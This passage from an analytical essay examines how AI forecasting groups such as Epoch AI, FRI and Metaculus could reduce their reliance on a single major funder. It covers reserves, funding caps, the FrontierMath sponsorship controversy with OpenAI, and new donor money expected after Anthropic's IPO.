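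How a five-year grant affects a group's agenda depends on the terms. General support would let Epoch change direction as AI changes, while a grant for counting data centres would keep it on that work even if something else mattered more by 2029. In either case the funder takes a risk, because it can't easily stop paying if the work becomes poor.

A cheaper way to protect a group's survival is for the funder to promise an exit grant, which would cover one more year of spending if the funder decides not to renew. At Epoch's 2025 spending, that grant would be $5 million. If the funder has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the expected cost is $500,000 a year, and the funder pays nothing extra while it stays. An exit grant would make losing the funder less frightening, but it would do little to reduce the funder's influence over the group's agenda.

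Reserves protect a group's ability to publish better than a funder's promise does, because the group already has the money. In 2025, Epoch raised $5.3 million more than it spent, enough to cover another year at the same level of spending. But if only the same funder can refill the reserve, the group will eventually depend on that funder again.

An *endowment* is a larger reserve that a group invests so that the returns cover its spending. To spend $5 million a year indefinitely at a 4% return after inflation, Epoch would need $125 million, about 2.6 times the total funding it lists from the funder. At the same return, about $41 million would cover ten years. The funder has already given Epoch more than that, though over several years. But Epoch's spending rose by 70% in 2025 alone, so $5 million a year may soon be too little.

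With an endowment, a group could study and publish what it liked without worrying about whether its grants would be renewed. It could also go on for years after its work had stopped being useful, and donors could do little about it. Many donors in this field would also object to the delay in spending, because someone who expects transformative AI by 2035 has little reason to give money that a group will spend in 2045.

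Epoch AI's investments are partly a response to this timing problem. It holds AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly, which is when it thinks its work will matter most. However, a crash in AI stocks would shrink its reserves just as donors with AI fortunes became poorer. Investors also use Epoch's data on chip sales and data centres, so its holdings give it a small financial interest in what that data shows, though it discloses them.

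### Limiting one funder's share

A group could cap the share of its income that comes from any one funder. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from a single source. This can work like matching, since a dollar from another donor allows Good Ventures to add roughly one more. The funder has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage this.

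Such a cap is strict when other donors are scarce. If they give *X* and the cap is *c*, the most a group can raise is

$$\frac{X}{1 - c}$$

By Epoch's own dates, about $1.73 million of the $10.3 million it raised in 2025 came from sources other than the funder. The table shows how much Epoch could have raised under different caps if those sources had given the same amount.

| Cap on the funder's share | Most Epoch could have raised | Difference from the $5 million it spent |
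|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.5 million | $1.5 million short |
| 67% | $5.2 million | $0.2 million left over |
| 80% | $8.7 million | $3.7 million left over |

A 50% cap on the funder's share of income would have forced Epoch to cut its spending by nearly a third or use up savings. It would also have given smaller donors a lot of power, because each dollar they gave would have allowed Epoch to accept a dollar from the funder. Losing Jaan Tallinn's $600,000 gift, for example, would have cost Epoch $1.2 million. A cap that starts at 90% and falls as other income grows would do less harm, but it would protect the group less at first.

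More donors would make a group financially safer if they made decisions largely independently and the group's costs did not grow to match the new funding. They could shift its agenda toward neglected questions, or they may all want the same popular project. A group might also write more cautiously with ten donors who each dislike a different conclusion than with one donor who tolerates all of them.

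### Promises about publication

A written promise of editorial independence costs almost nothing. The grant agreement can let the group decide what to publish and when, and limit the funder to checking facts in drafts. This protects a finished report from the funder but doesn't make the group's survival more secure, because the funder can still refuse to renew the grant without giving a reason.

When Epoch AI considers paid work, it asks six questions, including whether it would keep editorial independence, whether the client makes important decisions about AI, and whether the results will be public. Epoch weighs these considerations rather than applying them as strict rules, and it sometimes agrees to keep work private, for instance when it advises governments on sensitive topics. It has made a firmer promise to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, evidently because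 of FrontierMath.

### FrontierMath

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several potential funders for the full version before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and most of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor.

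Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. It had asked for permission to name the company, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before unveiling its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI was the only AI company that could see the problems. In its demonstration, o3 scored just over 25%, while other leading models had solved less than 2% of the problems, according to Fortune (2025).

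Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned about OpenAI's role only afterwards. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the LessWrong post that drew attention to the arrangement. Some had assumed that nobody outside Epoch would see the solutions.

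Besiroglu, who was still at Epoch, apologised in reply to the post. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who paid, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI lab was paying, without naming it, and later explained that the agreement had always allowed this. So although OpenAI's terms kept its name secret, Epoch was responsible for not telling every contributor that an AI company was involved. In June 2025, Epoch's director said it had been a mistake to disclose the funding only to contributors who asked.

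OpenAI's access caused a separate problem. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on FrontierMath. One contributor asked how anyone could check. Another reader pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by running the test on many trial versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. OpenAI's competitors could not do this with FrontierMath. Epoch planned to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to 50 of the problems, but it was still finishing that set when it published its clarification. Its lead mathematician believed that the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. Nobody in the discussion produced evidence that OpenAI had broken the agreement.

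The contract was probably small compared with Epoch's grants. One reader used the pay in Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The estimate assumed about 1,000 problems, but OpenAI commissioned only 300, so the true figure may be near the low end. Even $2 million is less than a third of the funder's April 2023 grant. Yet OpenAI got ownership of the work, early access to it and control over when the public learned who had paid. None of the funder's grants to Epoch is known to have included comparable rights.

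OpenAI's money made Epoch less reliant on one source, which would appear as an improvement in a calculation of the funder's share. However, it also brought a sharper conflict of interest over publication, because OpenAI had a commercial interest in one particular score, whereas the funder mostly benefits from accurate forecasts. Epoch had kept editorial independence over the results, but that can offer little protection if the sponsor owns the test and controls the disclosure.

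Epoch got to build a benchmark it wanted, and many people went on to use it. The damage to Epoch's reputation seems to have been limited. In a survey Epoch ran a year later, a policy researcher in Washington said that all camps trusted it highly, though Epoch chose which answers to publish.

For new benchmarks, Epoch AI has promised to keep ownership, offer AI companies equal access and name the sponsors before release. OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of 50 FrontierMath problems, and Epoch held back 20, a much larger fraction than before. Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot of the next version, which uses unsolved problems. Epoch still takes money from OpenAI, which later paid for work on the software that checks the answers.

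### What other paid work brings in

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have all paid Epoch for work, and Epoch ranks models from all four. In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind commissioned tests of how well their own models do mathematics. Epoch could lose a client over a harsh result, but having several competing clients makes it harder for one of them to demand special treatment. Paid work can also improve public research, as when Google DeepMind's commission improved Epoch's capabilities index.

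These contracts probably don't bring in enough to replace the funder. Subtracting every itemised gift from Epoch's 2025 total leaves about $345,000 for small donations, the Schmidt Sciences pilot and 13 commissioned projects. Even if the projects account for all of it, they average less than $27,000 each. That average looks too low, because Epoch's client list generally leaves out work worth less than $30,000, so Epoch may have counted some of the income in other years. Three times the $345,000 would still cover only about a fifth of what Epoch spent.

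Metaculus is better placed to sell services because it is a company with a platform that customers can use. It has sold the funder a forecasting tournament, and it could run similar ones for businesses and ministries. The effect on its agenda would depend on the customers. A bank might pay for questions about interest rates, and that income would help Metaculus survive the loss of the funder's platform grants, but it wouldn't lead to more forecasts about AI. Metaculus doesn't have to publish its sales, so outsiders can't tell how much it has sold.

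Little is public about FRI's income from sources other than the funder, as with Epoch. By the earlier estimate, those sources provided at most about 11% of FRI's income up to February 2025. If AI companies pay FRI, it faces the same conflict as Epoch does, and less is public about the terms.

By contrast, METR, which runs tests similar to some of Epoch's, accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.) METR has turned down donations to protect its impartiality, which makes it more dependent on philanthropy.

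### Other donors in late 2026

No other donor to this work is close to the funder in size. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the funder's recruiters say they expect to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI in 2026. They also advise dozens of other AI safety funders. Adding up every funder's budget would overstate how much alternative money is available, because some of it passes from one funder to another and can be counted twice, as the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns.

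The **Survival and Flourishing Fund** is the clearest independent source. Its money comes mainly from Tallinn, and it chooses grants through its own process. It gave $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). It estimated a total of $20 million to $40 million for 2026, and Epoch's 2025 costs alone would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that. Tallinn worries about many of the same risks as the funder, so the two could still lose interest in forecasting at the same time.

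**Schmidt Sciences** gets its money from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy. Of Epoch's institutional donors, its giving is probably the least correlated with the funder's, because it has a separate fortune and a broader interest in science. But its only listed gift to Epoch was for the FrontierMath pilot.

The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. Its managers planned to distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The old fund contributed about $2 million to the platform, so the successor may start with only around $700,000. The new fund will make its own decisions, but it has too little money to replace a grant to Epoch or FRI.

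**Lightcone Commons** lets several funders consider the same applications and share the cost of the ones they like. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. He listed $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Moskovitz among the likely contributions (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). If both wanted to fund a $900,000 project, Tallinn would pay $600,000 and Moskovitz $300,000.

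The platform makes fundraising easier, since a group can approach many donors with one application, but it is only partly independent of the funder. Moskovitz would supply roughly a fifth of the money. Tallinn's contribution depended on the others giving $10 million, and without Moskovitz, the listed amounts come to about $9.3 million. Losing Moskovitz's contribution might therefore mean losing Tallinn's too.

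People outside the funder's staff choose the grants. They include Yafah Edelman, Epoch's chief strategy officer, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts has agreed to join later rounds. They know the field well, but a competitor's employee could judge a forecasting group's application.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical AI safety research, shows that a group can attract several large funders at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters in 2025. The announcement doesn't break down the $30 million, so Coefficient Giving could still have provided most of it. Technical safety research also fits most of these donors' interests better than forecasting does.

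### Donors with AI fortunes

Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 could increase the supply of money far more than any of these funds. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of giving. Anthropic has put shares worth about $74 billion into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, which the company will match with about $53 billion more. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. If AI forecasting received 0.1% of the employees' pledges, it would get $23 million, about as much as Epoch's latest large grant.

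Almost none of the Anthropic money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until late that year. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and the Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable. Gifts to donor-advised funds could stay there for years, because the law sets no minimum annual payout. The value of the donated shares will also change with Anthropic's share price, which has already ranged from $111.50 to less than $88.

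Much of this money could be given on the funder's advice. Coefficient Giving looks for donors who can give more than $250,000 a year, and an Associated Press article published by KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, described it as well placed to handle the new donations. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Berger told an audience in July that he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Its role will depend largely on whether the new donors make their own decisions or leave them to its staff.

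An Anthropic employee who chose a forecasting group to fund without relying on Coefficient Giving would be independent of that funder, but not of the company whose models the group tests. The donor's remaining wealth would rise or fall with news about Anthropic, including its test scores. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would have an even more direct conflict of interest, since Anthropic owns it. A group could limit the effect of these conflicts by naming such donors and accepting only unrestricted gifts from them, or it could refuse money from AI companies and their executives, as METR does. Under METR's rule, Epoch would lose its AI company clients and could take nothing from Anthropic's founders while they still run the company.
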